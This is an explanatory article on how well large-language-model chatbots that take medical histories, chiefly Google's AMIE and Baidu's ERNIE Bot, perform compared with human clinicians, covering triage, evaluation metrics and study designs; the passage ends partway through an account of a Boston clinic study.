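# Chatbots that take medical histories compared with human clinicians

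## Medical histories, triage and how an agent can be compared with a clinician

A history-taking chatbot interviews a patient in ordinary language, usually before the patient sees a doctor, and passes what it gathers to the doctor. Researchers call it a conversational agent. Current agents run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Since 2025, several groups have published comparisons between these agents and human clinicians, some with people playing patients and some with real patients in clinics, hospitals and a consumer health app. The comparisons differ considerably in what they measure and in what the human clinicians could do, so a headline such as "more accurate than doctors" can mean several things.

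### From the first words to a decision

Care begins with the chief complaint, the main symptom or concern that brings the patient in. The clinician then takes a history by asking about the symptoms, past illness, medicines and circumstances before any examination or test. The clinician uses the answers to form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and later shortens the list through examination and tests. If a nurse, a form or a chatbot collected the history, the treating doctor gets an intake summary, a short account of the interview.

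Triage, which happens alongside history-taking, is the decision about how urgently a patient needs care and where. The resulting course of action, such as self-care, a doctor's appointment or an ambulance, is called the disposition. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than the reference judgement, and over-triage means rating the patient as more urgent. Under-triage may harm the patient, while over-triage mostly makes other patients wait longer.

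Even the chief complaint can take work to establish. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, point out that a patient who reports feeling dizzy may mean spinning, unsteadiness or faintness. In one of their hypothetical cases, a patient asks only for a thyroid test, and further questions reveal several months of tiredness, and poor sleep since a change of shifts three weeks ago. In another, a patient comes about a rash and then mentions breathlessness that began that morning. Triage staff need to hear about the breathlessness at once rather than in a complete summary at the end of a long interview.

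### How much the history decides

Medical teachers often say that 80% of diagnoses come from the history alone. Zander (2022), in *A History of Patient History-Taking*, looked for the source and found several small studies, starting with Robert Platt's in 1947. Platt wrote down a diagnosis for each of 100 patients after the history, after the examination and after any tests. The first diagnosis matched the last in 68 patients and came close enough in six more. The figures from the later studies Zander collected range from 56% to 88%, and the mean across all the studies is 75.9%. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, cite three of these studies for a figure of 75 to 80% and give it as a reason to expect a lot from an agent that interviews well.

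In *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975), physicians in a general medical clinic recorded their diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history, and again after examining the patient. The researchers checked the case records two months later. With only the letter and history, the physicians had named the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 patients. Some of this accuracy came from the letter, since the referring doctor's assessment was left unchanged in 37 of the 80, including four patients who still had no firm diagnosis after two months. Straight after the history, the physicians also predicted how the clinic would manage each patient, and they were right in only 60 of 80. This figure is more relevant to triage, because a triage decision is a judgement about management.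 Hampton and colleagues warned against applying their findings to other settings, particularly emergencies, where physical signs may matter most.

As Zander notes, a history taken face to face includes the patient's tone of voice and general appearance. A text chat has neither, so the 75 to 80% figure is a poor guide to what a chatbot could achieve. The figure may also credit the long interview with diagnoses that physicians could have reached from the chief complaint alone. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) covered 119 primary care visits, in which physicians formed a correct hypothesis from the chief complaint alone in 78% of cases and from the rest of the history in another 16%. An interviewer who misunderstands the complaint therefore starts at a disadvantage. Examination and quick laboratory tests mostly eliminated alternatives.

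### How well human clinicians do it

Clinicians and patients often give different accounts of why the patient came. Rueegg, Nickel and Bingisser (2021), in *Disagreements between emergency patients and physicians regarding chief complaint*, asked 6,722 consecutive emergency patients and their physicians, separately, what the chief complaint was. The two answers disagreed in 32.6% of cases. Patients named a median of two symptoms and physicians one. Disagreement was associated with heavier use of hospital resources and higher odds of admission (odds ratio 1.31), so it involves more than wording. The physicians were not necessarily wrong in these cases, because a doctor may rightly put the more dangerous problem first. But the record should then also keep the patient's own concern, as Sorin and Klang argue. An entry that lists only the physician's chosen symptom leaves that concern out.

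Changing one word in a question can affect how many of a patient's concerns go unmentioned. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) had 20 family physicians see four patients each in their usual way. They then randomly assigned each physician to ask, once the patient had stated the main concern, either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else". The 224 patients had filled in a survey of their concerns beforehand, so the researchers could count the ones that never came up. Compared with the usual visits, the "something" question reduced unmet concerns by 78%, while the "anything" question had no detectable effect. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to the "something" question and 53% to the other, according to *Changing one word in a question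 from the doctor*, a US government summary of the work. The added question did not make visits longer. A developer can build the better wording into an agent permanently, which is one reason to think software could do this part of the job well.

Doctors are often criticised for interrupting patients. In *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* (2018), Naykky Singh Ospina and colleagues analysed 112 encounters recorded during trials of decision aids. The doctors asked about the reason for the visit in only a third of them, as the medical journal CMAJ reported, and interrupted the answer after a median of 11 seconds. In *Physicians Interrupting Patients* (2019), Mohammed and Yeung replied that patients who were not interrupted needed a median of only six seconds, so many of those who were interrupted had probably already made their point. Failing to ask at all looks more serious than interrupting.

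*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) provides a very large baseline for triage. It covers 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California, where triage nurses sort arrivals into five levels of urgency. By the study's definitions, the nurses misjudged 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. Their sensitivity for critically ill patients was 66%, meaning that about a third of those patients did not get a high enough rating. Nobody could have scored 100%, because the definitions use what happened afterwards (the treatments given, the tests used, admission to intensive care), which a nurse cannot know at triage. An agent that misjudges a fifth of cases may be better or worse than the nurses, depending on which cases it misjudges.

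### Forerunners

Attempts to collect the history without the doctor go back at least to the Cornell Medical Index, a printed form of 195 questions that patients filled in before the interview. *The Cornell Medical Index* (Brodman and Erdmann, 1949) reported that the form, designed to save physicians' time, gathered much the same data as a thorough hospital history. Online symptom checkers came later. These websites and apps apply rules or probability tables to a user's symptoms and return likely diagnoses with triage advice. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies of them and found that the correct diagnosis came first in 19 to 37.9% of cases and the triage advice was right in 48.8 to 90.1%. In one study, diagnostic accuracy ranged from 5% to 50% across checkers given the same cases. The best-known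 company in the field was Babylon, in London. Its staff, with a co-author at Imperial College, reported in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018) that its system matched doctors' diagnostic accuracy on written cases and gave safer triage advice on average. According to Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023), its founder announced that the chatbot had scored 81% on a medical exam, against an average of 72% for doctors. Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong reviewed the evidence in a letter to *The Lancet*. They found nothing convincing to show that the system outperformed doctors and thought it might do significantly worse, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018).

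### How a language-model agent picks its next question

A language model continues the text it is given. In an interview, that text is the developer's instructions, called the prompt, followed by the conversation so far, and the model continues it with the next question. By default, a consumer chatbot mostly responds to what the user brings up, so the conversation is user-led. To make it agent-led, so that the agent chooses what to ask, developers have to use the prompt or software built around the model.

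The simplest design gives the model a list of things to ask about. The prompt in *Note2Chat* (2026) has the model play a doctor and, for each symptom, consider asking about site, onset, character, spread, associated symptoms, timing, severity, and what makes it better or worse. At the end the model must name five diagnoses. *DiagLink* (2026) relies more on ordinary program code. The agent fills in a main history template and then a second one, drafts a differential diagnosis, and asks targeted questions until a stopping rule ends the interview. In *DocCHA* (2025), the model first infers the most likely diagnosis, then lists the kinds of background that bear on it (travel, medicines, family history) and asks about whichever are missing or uncertain. The weakness of this design is that a wrong first guess will steer the questions.

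*MedClarify* (2026) makes the choice by calculation. The system holds a probability for each candidate diagnosis, drafts several questions, and prefers the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. In the standard version, the expected information gain of a question q is

gain(q) = H(before) − average H(after the answer to q), where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

H is the entropy, measured in bits. It is zero when one diagnosis is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Suppose three causes remain, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and only the 2% one is dangerous. A question that cleanly separates one common cause from the other two causes gains almost 1 bit, while a question that settles whether the dangerous cause is present gains 0.14 bits. The question about the common causes therefore scores higher under the standard formula, which measures uncertainty but not the harm of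 a missed diagnosis. *MedClarify* uses an extended score, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each turn, and includes the standard formula as a comparison. Anyone who wants the dangerous cause checked first has to build that preference in.

AMIE, a research system from Google, keeps written notes with a running summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis and a list of missing information, and generates its questions from them (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). Before giving an assessment, it tells the patient what it has understood and invites corrections.

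It is uncertain how much the method of questioning matters. Breda and colleagues gave some agents the standard history questions and let others choose their own, and found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between the two groups. Both groups did better than a user-led chat.

### Four things a study may measure

A study may test whether the agent obtained the relevant facts, whether the conclusion drawn from them was right, whether care improved, or whether patients accept the agent and its use of their data. An agent can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

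A 58-year-old man types that he has indigestion. His history contains twelve relevant facts, including that he has had a burning feeling behind the breastbone for three weeks, that it is linked to heavy meals, and that antacids give some relief. He also smokes, drinks coffee, takes ibuprofen for a bad knee, and has a father with heart disease. Since the weekend, the feeling has also come on when he climbs stairs and gone away when he rests. This fact is urgent because the pattern suggests a heart problem. The agent records ten of the twelve facts correctly, misses the other two, and adds a false penicillin allergy.

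Recall is the share of the relevant facts that the agent recorded. Precision is the share of the recorded items that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower value.

- Recall = 10/12 = 83%
- Precision = 10/11 = 91%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 87%

The doctor has lost little if the two missing facts are the coffee and the ibuprofen, but if they are the coffee and the stairs, the doctor has lost the one fact that should have moved the man to the front of the queue. Recall, precision and F1 are the same in both cases because they count every fact equally. Counting urgent facts separately reveals the difference, since an agent that misses the stairs scores zero out of one. Sorin and Klang recommend reporting urgent omissions on their own and advise against an overall score weighted by severity.

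Counting facts has two further problems. First, the count doesn't show why a fact is missing. The agent may never have asked about exertion, or the man may have mentioned the stairs and the summary left them out, and a developer would fix those failures differently. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 100 emergency department notes in which GPT-4's summaries omitted clinically relevant information in 47% of cases, but the model was condensing notes that clinicians had already written, so the figure is not an estimate for patient interviews. Second, the total of twelve facts is known only because an actor is playing a patient from a written case, and a real patient comes with no such list. Sorin and Klang suggest asking patients separately beforehand what they hope to discuss, and keeping the answers from the agent. That would catch forgotten concerns, but it might well miss the stairs, since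 the man does not know that they matter.

The agent's final list of diagnoses ranks acid reflux first, gastritis second and angina third. Eight weeks later, the man's chart gives angina as the diagnosis. The researchers use the chart as the reference standard, the answer they treat as correct when they score accuracy. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list, so this case is a failure at top-1 and a success at top-3. The agent could have listed angina because of his age, his smoking and his father's medical history, without learning about the stairs. It also advised a routine appointment in two weeks, when the reference judgement was same-day care. A study that reported only top-3 accuracy would count this case as a success despite the dangerous under-triage.

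Reference standards vary in quality too. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, most studies of symptom checkers have followed a 2015 design, in which two physicians rated the right course of action for 45 written cases and then discussed their disagreements. Breda and colleagues relied on diagnoses that participants reported having received. If the reference answer is wrong, a chatbot or clinician that got the case right is marked as wrong.

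The transcript can't show whether care improved, because that also depends on what the doctor does after reading the summary. If the agent failed to ask the man about exertion, one doctor might ask anyway and order an ECG that afternoon, so that the omission does no harm, while another might read the account of reflux and not ask. Measuring the effect on care requires comparing patients who used the agent with similar patients who did not, on outcomes such as time to treatment and missed emergencies. A shorter consultation does not necessarily save time overall, since the patient may have spent a long session typing answers beforehand.

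The man gives the agent five stars because it was polite and never hurried him, but he doesn't know that it missed something. His rating is evidence of trust, which is whether people rely on a system. He can't judge the agent's trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves that reliance. He is glad for his doctor to read the conversation but would object to a company training a model on it, and that objection would not show up in a satisfaction survey about the chat.

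### What the agent is compared with

The most demanding comparison is between the agent and a clinician who also conducts an interview. To keep it fair, researchers often use patient actors, who are trained to play a patient from a written case. The format follows the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a medical-school test in which clinicians see such actors and are scored on set criteria. AMIE's developers used this design to compare it with primary care physicians (PCPs), the general doctors whom patients see first. The design tests both how well the agent and the clinicians ask questions and how well they reason about the answers. It can still put the clinicians at a disadvantage, as when the physicians compared with AMIE had to work by typed chat.

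In other studies the clinician only reads the agent's transcript. Breda and colleagues had clinicians write their own differential diagnoses from conversations that the agent had conducted, and other clinicians then compared the lists without knowing who had written them. This design tests only reasoning from a fixed set of facts. It cannot show that the agent interviews better than a doctor, because the doctors did not interview the patients. In the case of the man on the stairs, a clinician who immediately suspected a heart problem from the transcript could not have asked him about it.

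Usual care is whatever patients would get without the agent, such as a nurse's questions, a short form or perhaps nothing. Comparison with usual care is what matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt an agent, but the result depends heavily on how good that care is. In a randomised trial of PreA, a Chinese chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, the specialists rated its reports more helpful than control reports that contained only the patient's age and sex, as Sorin and Klang note. Comparing PreA with a decent paper questionnaire would have been a harder test.

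In the clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues, evaluators compared the diagnoses of the agent AMIE with those of the doctors who then saw the same patients. The doctors had received AMIE's transcript before the visit and could also examine the patient, so their diagnoses were not independent of AMIE and were based on different information.

Finally, a study may compare an agent with another chatbot, as Breda and colleagues did when they randomly assigned app users to five versions of their chatbot. Such a study can identify the better design, but it doesn't compare either one with a clinician. Its results also date quickly, because the models are soon replaced. The plain chatbot in that comparison was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and AMIE's clinic version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models were several generations old by late 2026.

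## AMIE and primary care doctors interviewing patient actors

In three studies, Google's researchers had AMIE and human clinicians interview the same patient actors. The original AMIE worked by text chat and could tell the patient anything a doctor might. A later version took the history but had to leave diagnosis and advice to a supervising doctor, and the August 2026 version sees and hears the patient over a video call. AMIE outscored the doctors on most measures in all three studies. It is less clear how much of its advantage came from better interviewing, which the original study tested directly.

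### Training on simulated consultations

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, by continuing its training on chosen examples. These included 11,450 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 65 clinician-written summaries of hospital notes, and about 89,000 transcripts of real visits to American doctors.

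The real transcripts missed many conditions and were full of interruptions, slang and references that only the people in the room would understand. The researchers therefore had AMIE generate its own consultations, a method known as self-play. For each condition, AMIE wrote a patient's case using passages from a web search. It then played a patient answering from the case, a doctor asking questions, and a moderator deciding when the conversation was over. AMIE also played a critic, which had the correct diagnosis and gave the simulated doctor feedback. The doctor then interviewed the same patient again from the start. After two rounds, the researchers filtered out conversations that had ended in a wrong diagnosis, trained AMIE on the rest, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. Each cycle produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions.

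Tu and colleagues acknowledge that a critic can only reward what its instructions describe as good. A program can check a diagnosis against the case, but it has no correct answer to check empathy against. The simulated patients also had instructions to answer truthfully, and their conversations averaged 21 turns, compared with 150 in the real visits. AMIE therefore got much of its practice in short, focused exchanges with cooperative patients.

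AMIE goes through three steps to write each reply. It first updates its notes on the patient and assesses the urgency of the case and its confidence in the diagnosis. It then uses these notes to draft a reply that asks further questions or advises the patient to seek emergency care. Finally, it revises the draft to remove factual errors and repetition and to make sure it shows empathy.

### The study of 159 scenarios

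Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 board-certified primary care doctors, ten in Canada and ten in India, who had a median of seven years' experience after residency. Twenty actors from the same two countries played patients from 159 written scenarios, each with a correct diagnosis and a set of acceptable alternatives. The scenarios covered heart, lung, digestive and neurological problems, as well as internal medicine, urology, obstetrics and gynaecology. They included no paediatric or psychiatric cases.

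Each simulated patient had two live text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order. The researchers did not tell the actors which was which, and instructed AMIE and the doctors not to reveal it. Afterwards AMIE and the doctor each listed three to ten possible diagnoses, and proposed tests, treatment and follow-up. Three specialists in the relevant field then judged both consultations without knowing who had conducted them, and a majority vote decided whether a diagnosis counted as correct.

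The specialists also rated each consultation on 32 items, and the actors rated it on 26. Many items came from PACES, a clinical exam for physicians in the UK, and from the UK General Medical Council's questionnaire for patients' feedback on their doctors. Others came from a review of good practice in patient-centred communication.

AMIE's list contained the correct diagnosis significantly more often than the doctors' list, whether the specialists counted only the top diagnosis (p = 0.0017) or the full list. AMIE always named ten conditions, while the doctors named 5.4 on average, which gave AMIE an advantage in the full-list comparison but did not affect the top-diagnosis result. The difference in accuracy was clearest in respiratory and internal medicine. It was not statistically significant in cardiology, gastroenterology or the mixed group, though the study was too small to compare specialties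 properly.

The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 items, including those for history-taking. The history-taking items covered the presenting complaint, other symptoms, past illness, medicines, and family and social history. The ratings did not differ significantly on the other two items, which were whether the advice about moving to an in-person or video visit was appropriate and whether AMIE or the doctor had made things up. The actors preferred AMIE on 25 of 26 items. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied in only 46 cases.

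Doctors rarely take a history by live text chat, and Tu and colleagues concede that the format may have been unfair to them. The doctors had two practice sessions, while AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated chats. AMIE also wrote much longer replies, which may have looked like extra care and revealed which partner was the machine. The researchers defend the format on the grounds that people already use language models this way and that both sides worked under the same restriction. That makes the study a fair comparison of typed consultations, but not of ordinary practice. Alan Karthikesalingam, one of the researchers, told *Nature* in January 2024 that the result "in no way means that a language model is better than doctors" at taking a history, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Is Google’s healthcare AI more human than human physicians?* The format matters less for the diagnostic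 result, since the doctors could consult the transcript when they wrote their lists.

Another objection is that Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study and employed all of its authors. Blinded specialists scored the consultations, which guards against favouritism in the marking, but the developer chose the scenarios, the format and the measures. Tu and colleagues gave *Nature*'s reviewers access to AMIE but have not released the model, citing the safety risks of unmonitored use. In June 2026, Google published a study of AMIE managing disease over several visits. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre argued that nobody can ultimately rely on a system that outsiders cannot evaluate. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that general-purpose models had scored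 about as well as AMIE on one of that study's benchmarks, so AMIE's advantage may come more from general progress in AI than from its own design.

### Better questions or better reasoning

AMIE's greater accuracy could have come from asking better questions or from making better use of the answers. To find out which, Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose the patients from transcripts of the doctors' interviews. It was about as accurate as it had been with its own transcripts (p = 0.49 for the correct diagnosis). Patients also said a similar number of words to AMIE and to the doctors. When the researchers cut the conversations short, the first ten turns from either set of transcripts were enough for an accurate list of possible diagnoses. Tu and colleagues concluded that AMIE was about as good as the doctors at eliciting information and better at interpreting it.

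This is the study's most useful result for anyone interested in history-taking, but it has some weaknesses. Finding no difference in 159 cases does not prove that the transcripts were equally good. An automated grader marked this test, and it was less favourable to AMIE than the specialists were. When it compared AMIE's lists with the doctors' own, AMIE had a significant advantage only when four or more diagnoses were counted, where its longer lists helped. The evidence that AMIE reasoned better about the most likely diagnosis therefore comes mainly from the specialists.

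The researchers also did not have doctors diagnose patients from AMIE's transcripts. That test would have been more relevant to a clinic that wants an agent to interview patients and a doctor to make the decisions.

The specialists rated AMIE's history-taking higher, but its transcripts led to no better diagnoses. One explanation is that examiners give credit for a full family history or an orderly review of symptoms even when the diagnosis does not depend on it. Such details can still matter for treatment, so the higher ratings have some value, but they are weak evidence that AMIE gathers more of the information needed for a diagnosis.

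### Taking the history without giving advice

Diagnosing and treating individual patients is regulated, and a licensed professional must be accountable for it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) therefore divided the consultation between an agent and a doctor. Their agent, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It took a general history, drafted a differential diagnosis, asked further questions to test it, and then summarised the conversation for the patient to correct. A separate program checked each reply for individual medical advice (any diagnosis or recommendation for that patient) and could revise the reply up to three times.

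After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note in the standard SOAP format, which covers what the patient reported (subjective), measurements and findings (objective), an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The supervising doctor later reads the note and message alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups of American clinicians under the same ban on advice. One group was 20 PCPs with a median of 4.5 years' experience, and the other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but often work under a doctor's supervision. Actors played each of 60 scenarios by text chat, once with g-AMIE and once with each group. Twenty PCPs with more experience supervised without knowing who had taken the history, and another 19 PCPs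 rated the results.

| Share of the 60 scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | PCPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview free of individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (automated grading) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after supervision rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
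| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

g-AMIE also covered more of the warning signs. Each scenario listed ten "red flag" symptoms that examiners considered important to ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% in the two human groups. This is better evidence of fuller questioning than the original study offered. But g-AMIE still missed more than a third of the warning signs. Vedadi and colleagues reply that a good clinician would not ask about all ten in every case. That is reasonable, though it also means that a higher score does not necessarily indicate a safer interview.

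The ban on advice probably lowered the doctors' performance more than g-AMIE's. Medical schools often teach students to form a diagnosis while they take the history, and PCPs are used to telling patients what they think. In this study they had to suppress that habit while interviewing by text chat, without training for the task. Vedadi and colleagues say that their results probably underestimate clinicians and should not be used to judge any of the three professions. The figures for obeying the ban are uncertain because a single rater judged each conversation. In earlier AMIE dialogues, three raters had agreed on whether a turn contained advice for only 80% of turns. The rater found no definite advice in any g-AMIE interview. In one of the doubtful cases, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

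The supervision worked less well than the headline results suggest. Supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. In 43.3% of cases, the independent raters thought the supervisor had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately. This may be partly because a note that already has the right diagnosis leaves little to improve. Vedadi and colleagues add that the supervisors had no special training and that doctors disagree about what makes a good note.

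Supervisors caught invented or misremembered details, and their edits improved the follow-up plans. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. But the study does not establish that a doctor's review makes g-AMIE's diagnoses safer, although the review does leave a doctor accountable for them.

The review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a complete text consultation had in the original AMIE study. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', because g-AMIE's were longer.

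### Adding sight and sound

Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, addressed the objection to text chat by having the doctors consult by video. The new AMIE uses prompts to direct two general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It splits the work among three agents because careful reasoning takes too long for natural conversation. A "talker" handles the spoken conversation, using only the last five seconds of video. A "planner" updates the diagnoses and selects the next question or examination, while a "perception" agent analyzes a longer stretch of video and keeps a list of signs such as a cough. The talker uses the other agents' latest notes without waiting for them to finish. In simulated consultations, it took 2.6 seconds on average to reply, compared with 21.4 seconds for an earlier audio-visual system.

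Fifteen professional actors played 100 scenarios three times each: with AMIE by video, with AMIE by text, and with one of ten American primary care doctors by video. Twenty other primary care doctors scored the consultations. AMIE had no on-screen face, so the researchers asked the interviewing doctors to turn their cameras off, but these doctors could still see and hear the patient.

AMIE's top diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77% (p = 0.039). The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 98% of cases and the doctors' in 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. AMIE wrote its final list after the call, when it had time to combine several drafts, so these figures reflect more than its reasoning during the call. On checklists written for each case, the narrowest gap was in history-taking, where AMIE scored 86% and the doctors 78%. AMIE led by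 14 percentage points in clinical reasoning, and scored 74% to the doctors' 47% in perception and examination. Consultations took about nine minutes with both AMIE and the doctors.

These results weaken the text-chat objection but do not remove it. AMIE kept its advantage when the doctors could speak to patients and see them, but the doctors had their own cameras off, so they could not show a patient how to do a movement or build rapport through facial expression. They also tended to rely on questions where AMIE talked patients through an examination, which Nagda and colleagues attribute to the doctors' habits from in-person care. The researchers say it remains unclear whether all the extra examinations are worth the patient's time and effort.

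Comparing AMIE's text and video versions gives the best indication of what sight and sound added. With video, AMIE's overall checklist score rose from 75% to 83%, mostly because of perception and examination, but its diagnostic accuracy was about the same. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the text version already did so well on these cases that it had little room to improve, and that a question can often make up for a missed visual sign. They had not designed the scenarios to be impossible to handle by text. The actors found video more convenient (88% against 71%) and felt better understood (90% against 81%). One said it was easier to show a painful arm movement than to describe it.

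AMIE's vision was also unreliable. In separate tests on short clips, it scored 3% on nystagmus (rapid involuntary eye movements), 24% on tremor, and 29% on mood and emotional expression. In one consultation, AMIE did not detect that a patient had moved the left knee instead of the right. Evaluators also found cases where it failed to warn patients about danger signs.

The actors could probably tell AMIE from the doctors because its voice sounds synthetic. They favoured the doctors for building rapport and partnership, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Google's announcement, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, however, Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) write that actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with the doctors. The paper's account deserves more weight because it reports the ratings item by item.

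### ERNIE Bot: accurate diagnosis from a thin history

A study by university researchers shows that a good diagnostic score may be weak evidence of a good interview. In *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (2025), Si, Meng and colleagues tested the free version of ERNIE Bot 3.5, a general chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, between December 2023 and April 2024. Two trained people played patients, one with unstable angina (a dangerous form of heart-related chest pain) and one with asthma. They stated a main complaint, gave scripted answers to the chatbot's questions, and then asked for a diagnosis. The researchers varied six facts about the patient, such as age, wealth and insurance, which made 64 profiles. They ran each profile three times for each disease, for a total of 384 trials.

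ERNIE Bot named the correct diagnosis in 77.3% of the trials but completed only 20.3% of the questions and recommended tests that guidelines treat as essential. For asthma, it completed 5.1% of them and was still right 78.1% of the time. The two cases were textbook ones, so the opening complaint probably revealed much of the diagnosis. The scoring was also generous, since a correct diagnosis anywhere in the reply counted. When the researchers counted only the first diagnosis, accuracy fell to 55.5%.

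For comparison, the researchers arranged 40 simulated-patient visits to primary care providers in Luohe, a mid-sized Chinese city, and ran 40 trials each with ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in February 2025.

| Average score or share of consultations | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | Luohe providers | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential checklist items completed | 20.3% | 37.1% | 53.3% | 64.6% |
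| Correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 25.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one correct medicine | 94.3% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 91.9% | 35.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one inappropriate medicine | 57.8% | 20.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The Luohe providers completed more of the essential list than ERNIE Bot but diagnosed far fewer patients correctly. The newer chatbots did better on both measures but ordered as many needless tests. According to *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare*, an article about the study in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, recommendations for a wheezing patient sometimes included antibiotics or a CT scan, which the guidelines don't support.

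ERNIE Bot's longer lists of medicines explain part of this pattern. It recommended about four medicines per consultation, while the Luohe providers prescribed fewer than one. A longer list is more likely to contain a correct medicine, but also a wrong one. Si and colleagues found that unnecessary items made up a similar share of what chatbots and providers ordered. Because the chatbots ordered more, a patient who followed all their advice would still undergo more needless tests and take more unsuitable drugs. ERNIE Bot also recommended more medicines to patients who presented themselves as wealthy than to poorer ones with the same disease (4.45 against 3.73).

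These results don't apply directly to AMIE, which is a different system with a more structured interview, but they expose a weakness in one of the measures Vedadi and colleagues used. Their automated grader counted how many of the recommended next steps appeared in the plan, so a plan could score well even if it included unnecessary steps. Human raters partly made up for this by also judging whether the plans were appropriate.

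### What patient actors leave out

All of these studies used actors because the researchers then know the right answer, several interviewers can question the same patient, and a bad recommendation harms nobody. But an actor has read the script, so someone playing the man with indigestion would know about the pain on the stairs and report it clearly when asked. Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford who has consulted for Google DeepMind, told the Science Media Centre that real patients may not recognise which symptoms are important, or struggle to describe them. The actors in the study by Tu and colleagues were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who were presumably better than most patients at giving a clear account.

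Patients who express themselves less clearly may get worse results. Tu and colleagues tested AMIE on computer-simulated patients with different personalities. It performed well with most of them but diagnosed less accurately when the patient had low English literacy. Simulations do not reliably reveal such problems, since an Oxford trial of chatbots used by the public found that simulated users did not predict real users' failures.

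Using actors also limits which illnesses a study can include. Nagda and colleagues left out skin conditions, which actors cannot imitate convincingly, and had trouble recruiting older actors for diseases that mainly affect the elderly. Only a small minority of the scenarios in the original AMIE study described patients with no new disease, whereas much of primary care is ruling disease out. An agent that diagnoses new disease too readily would therefore lose few marks on these scenarios.

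Si and colleagues defend the use of patient actors by citing research in which health workers treated simulated patients much as they treated real ones. That research supports using actors to study how clinicians behave, but it does not show that actors describe illness the way patients do, which matters more for an agent that depends entirely on the patient's words. AMIE has since interviewed real patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic, and Palepu and Schaekermann report that a nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a virtual care company, is under way.

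## AMIE before real appointments at a Boston clinic

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston clinic described a health problem to AMIE by text chat, and almost all of them saw a clinician about it within the next five days. The clinic, Healthcare Associates, is a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital. Brodeur and colleagues released the results as a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October. The study had a single arm, with no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE. It mainly tested whether AMIE could interview real patients safely and whether a busy clinic could work with it.

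The Boston version of AMIE was a general-purpose Gemini 2.5 model with no medical fine-tuning, whereas Tu and colleagues trained theirs on simulated consultations. The Boston version relied on prompts that doctors had helped refine.

### Who took part

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. These were prompt appointments for patients who triage staff had determined did not need emergency care. Participants had to be adults already registered with the clinic, with English as their primary language and a single chief complaint. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded anyone known to be pregnant. They also excluded patients with mental health complaints because earlier studies had not validated AMIE for psychiatric problems.

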